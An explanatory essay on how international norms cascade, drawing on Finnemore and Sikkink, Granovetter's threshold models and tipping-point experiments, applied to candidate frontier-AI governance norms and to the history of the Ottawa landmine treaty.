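# How quickly international norms on frontier AI could cascade

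## What is a norm cascade?

A norm cascade is the phase in the spread of an international norm when many states adopt it within a few years, largely because other states already have. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as states, armies or companies. Political scientists use the idea of a cascade to explain a recurring pattern in the history of treaties and rights, in which a new standard gains a handful of adopters over decades and then most of the world adopts it in a fraction of that time.

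The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the phase its name in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), which discusses everyday matters such as smoking, littering and recycling. He observed that people often go along with norms they privately dislike because open dissent brings shame. A small shock that makes dissent easier can start a run in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, until the defenders of the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. Sunstein called the run a norm bandwagon and the rapid shift to new norms a norm cascade, and he counted the fall of Communism among his examples. He called people who set out to change norms "norm entrepreneurs". Two years later, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) applied this vocabulary to relations between states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, and most later work on treaties follows their version.

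### How to detect a norm

A norm differs from other regularities of behaviour because it carries a sense of "ought". Breaking it draws disapproval, while keeping it draws praise, or no reaction if everyone takes it for granted. A norm also needs a group that holds it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that a norm against commercial cyber espionage began to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on, and that preaching by the United States had not created one. She also distinguishes norms, which tie specific actors to specific behaviours, from principles such as "information ought to be free", which don't assign an action to anyone in particular. A declaration that AI should be safe and beneficial is likewise a principle.

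Nobody can observe a norm directly, and inferring one from conduct would be circular, because researchers most want to know whether norms change conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink look instead at what governments feel they have to justify. Their example is the United States, which kept landmines in South Korea while a movement to ban the weapon was gaining support, and explained at length why it felt compelled to do so. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. The US government was therefore aware of the norm even though it had not changed its practice in Korea. This test is easy to meet, because a government that offers excuses knows that others hold the standard but may not share it.

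### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors, motives and mechanism.

| Stage | Who does the work | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimation, conformity, esteem | Socialisation, meaning praise, censure, sanctions and incentives |
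| Internalisation | Professions and state bureaucracies | Habit and professional values | Training and repeated practice |

Emergence is usually slow because a new norm has to displace an old one. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs like him need an organisation to work from, either a new one they create for the purpose or an existing one such as the United Nations, and they eventually need governments to take up the cause. They also face norm opponents (some scholars call them "antipreneurs"), who work to block or weaken the new norm. States usually write the emerging norm into treaties or the rules of international bodies before it spreads widely, and this settles what counts as a violation.

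The tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade is the level of adoption after which further adoption no longer depends on domestic pressure in each state. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put it at about a third of all states, based mainly on women's suffrage. Reaching it also depends on which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to a landmine ban, but France and Britain may have been, because they produced them.

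After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without domestic demand for it. Other scholars had called this contagion, but Finnemore and Sikkink find the word too passive, because early adopters and their allies actively press other governments to follow. They give three reasons why this pressure succeeds. The first is legitimation. A government with a bad reputation abroad loses trust and credibility there, and it may lose standing at home too, because citizens judge their rulers partly by comparison with other countries and by what foreigners think of them. The second is conformity, as governments want to belong and to show that their state behaves like others of its kind. The third is esteem, which concerns leaders as people, who want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that the evidence for conformity and esteem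 comes from psychological research on individuals and is hard to extend to states.

Sunstein describes cascades in which people reveal opinions they already held, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink describe states that were indifferent or even opposed to a norm signing up because of how abstaining would look. A state that joined for that reason may do little afterwards, so a fast cascade may not change much of what states do.

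The final stage is internalisation, when actors take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful or whether armies should spare medical staff. Internalised norms can still weaken. Finnemore's example is the rule against taking territory by force, which looked settled until Russia's actions in Crimea.

Many norms never reach the second stage. Some of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a tipping point. Finnemore, writing about cyberspace two decades after the original article, acknowledged that failure may be the most common outcome. Estimates of speed based only on the famous cascades are therefore too high, because they leave out the norms that stalled.

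### What "how fast" can mean

States usually put a norm into a treaty, which passes through several stages that can be years apart. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains the legal meaning of each stage.

Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording but binds nobody. States then sign it. If the treaty also requires ratification, as most major ones do, signing expresses a state's willingness to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force, meaning that it starts to bind its parties, typically after a fixed number of ratifications, and under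 some treaties these must include particular kinds of state. A state that has ratified becomes a state party, legally bound by the treaty, only once the treaty is in force.

Treaties can take years to enter into force even when their subject is dry. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations compiled its guide in 1999.

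A state can ratify a treaty without complying with it, meaning that its conduct does not match what the treaty requires. It can also ratify with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for that state. Declarations and memoranda of understanding, by contrast, need no ratification, so governments can conclude them quickly. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create obligations.

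A claim that a norm "spread in a year" means little unless the reader knows what the writer counted. Even specialists sometimes confuse signing a treaty with ratifying it. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the landmine treaty in December 1997, but the treaty only opened for signature that month, and nearly all the ratifications came later.

Comparing one case with another takes a fixed clock. Five dates will serve:

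1. The start, when an organised campaign begins or an event jolts governments into acting.
2. The agreed text, when negotiators adopt the wording.
3. Entry into force, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a rough sign that a norm has gathered a critical mass.
4. One-third of states, or about 65 today, counted as parties to a treaty or as endorsers of a declaration.
5. Near-universal membership, when only a small number of states remain outside.

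The third and fourth dates can fall in either order, depending on how many ratifications the treaty requires. The first date is the most open to judgement. For the first Geneva Convention, it could be 1859, when Dunant saw the battlefield of Solferino, or 1863, when he proposed his rules. Governments agreed the text in 1864, so reaching it took either five years or one. The dates also don't show whether the critical states have joined or whether anyone has changed their behaviour, so those have to be measured separately.

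### Frontier AI and five candidate norms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the term is awkward to put into law. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires a state department to reconsider that definition every year. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold ten times lower since June. A state legislature can make that change in one session, but amending a treaty requires the consent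 of every party unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Most AI norms mainly concern how companies behave, and states adopt them by making their companies comply. Five candidate norms stand out, listed here from least to most burdensome for a government.

The least demanding norm is for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a framework in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. The developer also ties its test results to decisions about development and release. California's SB 53 puts both practices into law. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer must report a critical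 safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Outside testing before release is a more demanding norm, since a government would need competent testers and the will to delay a product. SB 53 doesn't require such testing. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they can report that none did. Some voluntary arrangements go further. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on non-public information from Anthropic, though Anthropic kept the right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several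 organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. A state would have adopted the norm once its law barred developers from releasing a frontier model until someone outside their control had tested it.

Another norm is the duty to warn other governments. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. To adopt this norm, governments would have to agree on what counts as a notifiable incident, name a contact point in each capital and set a deadline for warnings. The drawback is that rivals could learn from a warning where a country's systems are weak.

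Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that states agree must never be allowed. One candidate comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building their own successors with no person in control. A red line would count as adopted only if a text said who must refrain from what, and national law applied the ban to the state's own military and intelligence services as well as to companies. The place of red lines in this ranking is debatable. States give up almost nothing by banning something no government wants to do, so they might accept such a ban well before they accept outside testing.

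Verified limits on training would require the greatest sacrifice, because a state would hold back its own industry based on what it believes about a competitor. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code, among other things, so a limit on loss alone would not restrict that stage.

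Checking compliance is the other difficulty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version would not stop a determined cheater, and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are more cautious, finding that the mechanisms they review vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Adoption would mean a declared ceiling, monitoring inside data centres in both the United States and China, and each government accepting the other's results.

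## How many states must adopt a norm before the rest follow?

Nobody has established a fixed number. Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate their figure of one-third of all states with just two cases, women's suffrage and landmines. Mathematical models of crowds and laboratory experiments give better support to the broader idea that adoption can start to drive further adoption. They also suggest that the threshold varies widely and is hard to predict.

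### Threshold models

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. His running example is joining a riot. A rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd than in a small one, so cautious people wait for the crowd to grow. Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must join before that person will.

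In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends after the first window because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds differ by one person, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

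The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is at or below x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t. In the next round, the participants are exactly the people whose thresholds r(t) has reached:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops at the first level where F(r) = r, because everybody willing to join at that level has already joined. A gap in the distribution of thresholds can stop a cascade early, even if most people would have joined a slightly larger crowd.

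Granovetter found the same fragility when he gave his 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, hardly anyone is willing to start, and the riot stalls at about six people or fewer. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average is still 25. A diplomat who knew only governments' average willingness to accept a norm therefore could not tell whether a few of them or nearly all would adopt it.

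Luck also matters. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where thresholds range evenly from 0 to 99%. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and that another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, even though they all come from the same population. The history of an international norm is like a single crowd, so the outcome of a campaign doesn't prove how keen governments were on the norm, and they may have been close to accepting one that failed.

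Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to such accidents. In the altered crowd, if any bystander joins on a whim, two people are rioting, so anyone with a threshold of 2 follows, and the rest join in turn. An election that brings in an unusually committed foreign minister could bridge a gap between states' thresholds in the same way. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* refines the model further by separating people who are certain to act from those who might, which allows a cascade to stop partway. This is closer to the record of treaties, since some states never join.

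Thresholds are also invisible. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) observed that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, which the paper called preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition appear slightly larger and sets off the kind of run that Sunstein described. The revolutions in Eastern Europe later in 1989 surprised both the leaders who fell and the people who overthrew them.

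Governments hide their preferences too. A state that relies on a powerful ally has reason to keep quiet about its support for a norm the ally opposes, so official statements may understate support before a cascade. Afterwards, the statements may overstate support, because governments that oppose the norm then have more reason to hide their views than those that favor it.

### What experiments have found

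*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test. The researchers placed 194 people, recruited online, in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, a "committed minority" who pushed an alternative name.

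In the five groups where the committed minority was below 25%, it failed, and on average 6% of the other participants were using its name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted the new name, with final uptake between 72% and 100%. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

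These results fit a model in which people choose the name that would have paid best over roughly their last dozen encounters. In the model, longer memories raise the minority required, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Their participants had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people outside the laboratory often care about the conventions they follow.

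*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports experiments without confederates, where any change had to start with the players themselves. Students, mostly in groups of 20, repeatedly chose between blue and green. Blue paid more at first, so it became the norm. Over time, green came to pay more for a growing number of players, until everyone would have gained from a switch. But two partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

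The tipping threshold in this game is the share of the group that must switch before the others gain by following, even if they expect to influence nobody. It equals 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the maximum penalty. The experimenters varied b and p, then held the threshold at 43% while they tried several ways of encouraging change.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
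|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers if change succeeds | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of the group's preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

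The sharp drop between 30% and 43% comes from a shortage of people willing to go first. In the model, players who believe that their own switch will bring the change forward by γ rounds have a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p, and they will go first if it falls to zero. At the 30% setting, where b/p is 0.4, this requires an expected gain of one and a half rounds. At the 43% setting, where b/p is 0.14, it requires about six.

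The poll did not change what players earned, and they already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so its main effect was probably to make each player expect the others to switch. A non-binding vote among governments might have the same effect. When players could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition, and so kept a norm that had become bad for all of them.

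Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) pooled many studies in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* and found an average tipping point of 27% in empirical work and 24% in models, with values from 10% to 43%. Their quantitative analysis covers cases in which a minority's norm became the majority's, so the averages do not show how likely a minority of a given size is to succeed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as typical but notes that the figure is sensitive to the structure of the network and to how people think.

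Some results fall outside that range. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people who meet in groups instead of pairs, and found that a very small minority can be enough when people have only a limited tendency to change their views. The appeal of the convention also matters. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), AI language models played a naming game, and it took a larger committed minority to overturn a name the models favoured than one they did not. Groups built on one version of Meta's Llama model abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority.

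### From people to governments

The players in all these games gain by doing what others do. Some international rules work this way, such as a shared format for reporting accidents, but norms of restraint often don't. When nearly everyone else has given up a weapon, the last country to keep it may gain a larger advantage from it than before, so its reluctance can grow as the norm spreads. Granovetter's basic model leaves this out, because anyone who would join a crowd of 50 would also join a crowd of 90. Diplomatic pressure has the opposite effect, since a holdout becomes more conspicuous as others join. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the government values what it is asked to give up. The possible advantage from holding out is the main reason not to apply laboratory percentages to arms control or limits on AI.

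Unlike anonymous players, governments can also talk beforehand and make conditional promises. If a treaty enters into force only after a set number of ratifications, a cautious state can ratify early without carrying the obligations alone. In this respect, states might switch to a new norm more easily than the students in San Diego did.

States are influenced more by some states than by others. In Granovetter's example, 48 of 100 people are rioting, and a bystander has a threshold of 50%, meaning he will join once half the crowd is rioting. If he weighs everyone equally, he stays out. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. If states likewise give more weight to neighbours and allies, the same number of adopters worldwide can persuade a state in one region but not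 a state in another. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of South Africa, whose support for the landmine ban under Nelson Mandela swayed other African governments in particular. They also suggest that thresholds vary with status, because states insecure about their international standing should embrace new norms most eagerly.

Rivalry can stop a cascade even when the material incentives favour it. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a coordination game around the 2020 US presidential election, in groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats. After a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for a random sample of its members so that the other option paid them more. When the options carried neutral symbols, the groups switched quickly, including many members whose own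 payments had not changed. When the options carried pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, which had no effect on anyone's pay, some members switched and others refused, and the groups remained in costly disagreement. A norm that governments come to associate with a rival bloc could stall in the same way.

Even if states behaved like Centola's participants, there are too few of them to have a precise tipping point. In his team's model, the tipping point is sharp only in populations above about 1,000, and over short periods it varies by chance between 20% and 30%.

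### The one-third rule

Finnemore and Sikkink write that tipping "rarely occurs before one-third of the total states in the system adopt". Their stronger example is women's suffrage. They date the start of the campaign to 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York. It took until 1930 for 20 states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The pace rose from one adoption every four years to more than two a year.

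Finnemore and Sikkink draw on a quantitative study by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who found that before 1930 no country had introduced women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. After 1930, international influences mattered far more, and some countries adopted it with no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were first, ahead of the great powers. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The cascade also did not need a treaty. It ran in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, as in regions that had no such body.

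The other case is the landmine ban, which had the support of 60 governments by May 1997 and gained 122 signatures that December.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and both are norms that did cascade. Every norm that becomes nearly universal must pass one-third of states at some point, so successes alone cannot show that this threshold matters. A fair test would include norms that stalled after reaching a third of states. The claim is also only that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have joined, although people often take it to mean that tipping usually happens once they have.

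Accelerating adoption is weak evidence that states are influencing one another. Suppose that states ignore one another and each adopts a norm when its own politics allow it, with the dates following a bell curve. The running total still starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. Everall and colleagues place the tipping threshold where adoption is speeding up fastest. On this curve that point comes at 16% of states, even though no state has influenced any other. On a logistic curve, the simplest model of pure contagion, it comes at 21%. With a few dozen adoptions spread over several decades, it would be hard to tell the two curves apart.

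The rush to adopt women's suffrage after 1930 may also not have been entirely a cascade. If 20 states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about 60 states. Adding 48 gives 68 adopters by 1950, more than the number of states that existed in 1930. Some of the late adopters must therefore have been new states, which were writing their first constitutions and had no old electoral law to defend. France, Italy and Japan gave women the vote in 1944 and 1945, amid the upheaval of the Second World War. A shock that hits many countries at once can look like a cascade, and could explain part of the rush, though this does not refute the finding that domestic campaigns mattered less after 1930.

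The starting date matters too. An international suffrage campaign began only in 1904, and counting from then, the first 20 adoptions took at most 26 years instead of 82.

The figures for the two cases also measure different things. The 20 suffrage states had changed their own laws, while the 60 landmine states had declared support for a treaty that did not yet exist. Signatures bunch together when a treaty opens on a fixed day. Entry into force is not a neutral marker of critical mass, since the required number of ratifications partly reflects what negotiators could agree on. Centola's 25% is close to a third, but it doesn't support the rule because it counts people who promote the new convention unconditionally, while a third of states would include many that joined only because others had.

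Researchers could test for a threshold more directly with event-history models, which estimate the chance that a state still outside a treaty will join in a given year. Such a model would include domestic pressure, adoption by neighbours and allies, and the share of all states that had already joined. If states became steadily more likely to join as others did, that would show influence but not a threshold. Evidence for a threshold would be a level of adoption beyond which domestic pressure suddenly matters less. Researchers would have to estimate that level from the data instead of assuming one-third, and check whether it also appears for other treaties, including unsuccessful ones. The suffrage study comes closest to this standard because it found different causes before and after 1930, but it covers only one norm.

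### Critical states

For some norms, the effect depends on which states adopt them, not how many. Suppose that only two of the United Nations' 193 members, A and B, carry on a dangerous activity, and that each will give it up only if the other does, however many other states adopt a norm against it. The remaining 191 states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 190, meaning the number of states that must adopt the norm before they will. These states adopt one after another until all 191 have joined. Adoption is then 99%, well past any proposed tipping point, but the harm is unchanged because A and B are still waiting for each other.

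A small change stops the cascade sooner. Suppose 100 of the 191 states refuse to join until A or B does, perhaps because they see no point in a rule that leaves out the main offenders. If the other 91 have thresholds from 0 to 90, all of them join, but the cascade then stops at 47% of states, even though adoption has passed one-third.

Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a norm can cascade without every critical state, as the landmine ban did after the United States refused to sign. A norm can gain many adopters this way, but whether it still serves its purpose depends on how the harm arises. Partial adoption of the landmine ban does some good because each country that stops laying mines spares people from those mines, whereas partial adoption achieves nothing in the example of A and B.

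A joint commitment would break the deadlock. A and B could sign an agreement that binds neither until it binds both, if each can check what the other is doing. Adoption by these two states, about 1% of the total, would then achieve more than adoption by the other 191. Among the candidate norms for frontier AI, incident reporting can do some good in each country that adopts it. Verified limits on training are closer to the case of A and B, with the United States and China as the two states.

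## How did the landmine ban spread, and why are states leaving it?

The ban on antipersonnel mines spread quickly because a group of governments abandoned talks where any state could block a decision and wrote their own treaty in under a year. More than 120 states signed it within days, and about three-quarters of the world's states joined within eight years. Since December 2025, five members that border Russia have left, arguing that they may need mines to stop an invasion.

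An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. It can lie in the ground for decades after a war and kill civilians as easily as soldiers. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by remote control.

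### From campaign to treaty

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments first addressed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, including in later talks on autonomous weapons. A review conference opened in Vienna in autumn 1995, failed to reach agreement there, and finished in Geneva in May 1996. It tightened the rules, for instance by requiring mines to be detectable with metal detectors, but still allowed armies to lay them.

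That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a strategy conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. He closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa Process. Only governments that accepted the aim of a total ban took full part, so opponents could not spend the year arguing over whether to have one.

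The last round of negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputed points. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay before the ban applied in full, permission to keep the mines that protect its anti-tank weapons, and a right to withdraw if attacked. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. Under consensus rules, it could have blocked the text until it got its exceptions.

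The dates in this table from September 1997 onwards come from the treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. The intervals are approximate.

| Step | Date | Since the campaign began | Since Canada's invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign founded | October 1992 | – | – |
| Canada's invitation | 5 October 1996 | 4 years | – |
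| Agreed text | 18 September 1997 | 4 years 11 months | 11 months |
| Opening for signature | 3 December 1997 | 5 years 2 months | 14 months |
| 40th ratification | 16 September 1998 | 5 years 11 months | 23 months |
| 65th ratification (one-third of states) | 19 February 1999 | 6 years 4 months | 28 months |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 6 years 5 months | 29 months |
| 100th ratification | 21 July 2000 | 7 years 9 months | 45 months |

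In Ottawa, 121 states signed on 3 and 4 December, and Kenya signed a day later, bringing the total to the usually cited 122. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified on the first day. Ratification by any 40 states would bring the treaty into force, so no single government could delay it. Global Rift quotes Canada's Library of Parliament, which calls the treaty's entry into force the fastest of any multilateral arms treaty.

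The treaty entered into force less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation, but almost six and a half years after the campaign began. The shorter figure leaves out the years when campaigners won over the governments that accepted the invitation, and when the consensus talks visibly failed. Ratifications did not reach a third of states until early 1999, almost two years after about a third had declared their support.

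The pace at which states joined also slowed. By the end of 2007, 156 states had joined, and only ten more joined in the next seventeen and a half years. Some states took many years to ratify after signing. Poland signed in December 1997 and ratified fifteen years later, and the Marshall Islands, which signed on the same day, did not ratify until March 2025. Membership peaked at 166, with 31 states still outside.

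### How campaigners persuaded governments

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, uses the campaign against landmines to explain how groups without armies or votes could change the way states prepare for war. The first step was to make mines a public issue. Armies had treated them as ordinary equipment, like barbed wire. Campaigners and surgeons presented photographs and testimony from Cambodia, Angola and elsewhere, often of children who had lost limbs, and the evening news began to cover what had been a subject for military manuals.

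Campaigners also tied the new norm to older ones. Governments already accepted that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they already regarded chemical weapons with particular disgust. Campaigners argued that armies using landmines cannot make this distinction, because the victim sets off the weapon, and that landmines therefore belonged in the same category as chemical weapons. A government could accept this argument without adopting a new principle.

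Price's article takes its title from a shift in the burden of proof. Normally, whoever wants to ban a weapon has to show that it does unacceptable harm. The campaign demanded that armies show why they needed mines, and many had never had to make that case. Ministers who argued that mines were militarily necessary also now had to answer soldiers as well as charities. In spring 1996, the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, which found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That same spring, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

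Shaming worked on companies too. Human Rights Watch identified 47 American firms that had made mines or their parts and asked each to renounce the business. Seventeen, including Motorola, agreed.

Three governments' actions in 1997 mattered more than most. One was South Africa, a former producer, which renounced landmines in February and hosted the first continental conference of African experts on mines in May. Its ambassador, Jacob Selebi, then chaired the treaty negotiations in Oslo. Of the 121 states that signed in Ottawa, 36 were African, about two-thirds of the continent's states. South Africa was also one of five states that promised to apply the core of the ban before it entered into force.

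Britain switched to supporting the ban in May, three weeks after an election brought Labour to power, and France committed to it that summer, also under a new government. Both countries produced mines, held permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and ratified the treaty in July 1998. Their support made it harder to dismiss the ban as a project for countries with nothing to give up. That support depended partly on luck, since the two elections fell during the fourteen-month negotiation for reasons unrelated to mines. If the campaign had run two years earlier, both governments might have been unwilling.

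Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, disputes how far shaming explains the early rush to join the ban. She argues that governments joined early because they wanted to be leaders and because campaigners praised those that went ahead. On her account, American, Russian and Chinese opposition helped the ban, and leading states and campaigners deliberately set off a cascade earlier than the standard theory predicts.

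The prestige explanation fits Canada and South Africa well. A middle power gains little prestige from a treaty that the United States has written, and much more from one that succeeds despite US objections. The explanation fits Britain less well, because Britain joined late and had to reverse its policy. Probably both accounts are right about different governments, and the pioneers joined for praise while many of the rest joined because they feared standing apart. If prestige drives the first phase, a campaign can start without any great power, but it needs a few governments that want the prestige of leading on the issue.

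### What the ban achieved without the great powers

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Adam Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015) that a treaty can still influence powerful outsiders, because other states treat its rule as a general standard and expect outsiders to respect it too. His main example is the United States, which used antipersonnel mines in the 1991 Gulf War and is not known to have used them since, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 it adopted most of the treaty's terms as policy everywhere except Korea.

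American restraint is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it appears, because some of it predates the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Successive presidents have also loosened and tightened the policy. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, records that the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024, seemingly reversing the export moratorium.

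Other states outside the treaty showed less restraint, even in its best years. Russian forces laid mines in Chechnya from 1999, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. The norm may have made using mines embarrassing for these governments, but it didn't stop them.

The evidence is much stronger for members. According to Landmine Monitor, 94 have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. This is better evidence of changed conduct than a vote or a speech, because a state that destroys its mines has spent money and would have to buy or build new ones to regain the option of using them. Some stocks were old and some owners had no likely enemy, though, so not all of these states would necessarily have used their mines otherwise. Global Rift, drawing on the 2026 edition of the survey, reports that 32 members have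 cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia. Clearance continues elsewhere, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the number of antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025 at 115,000.

Production and trade also shrank but did not end. Landmine Monitor lists 12 countries, all outside the treaty, that make or acquire antipersonnel mines or have not ruled out doing so. Four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing them.

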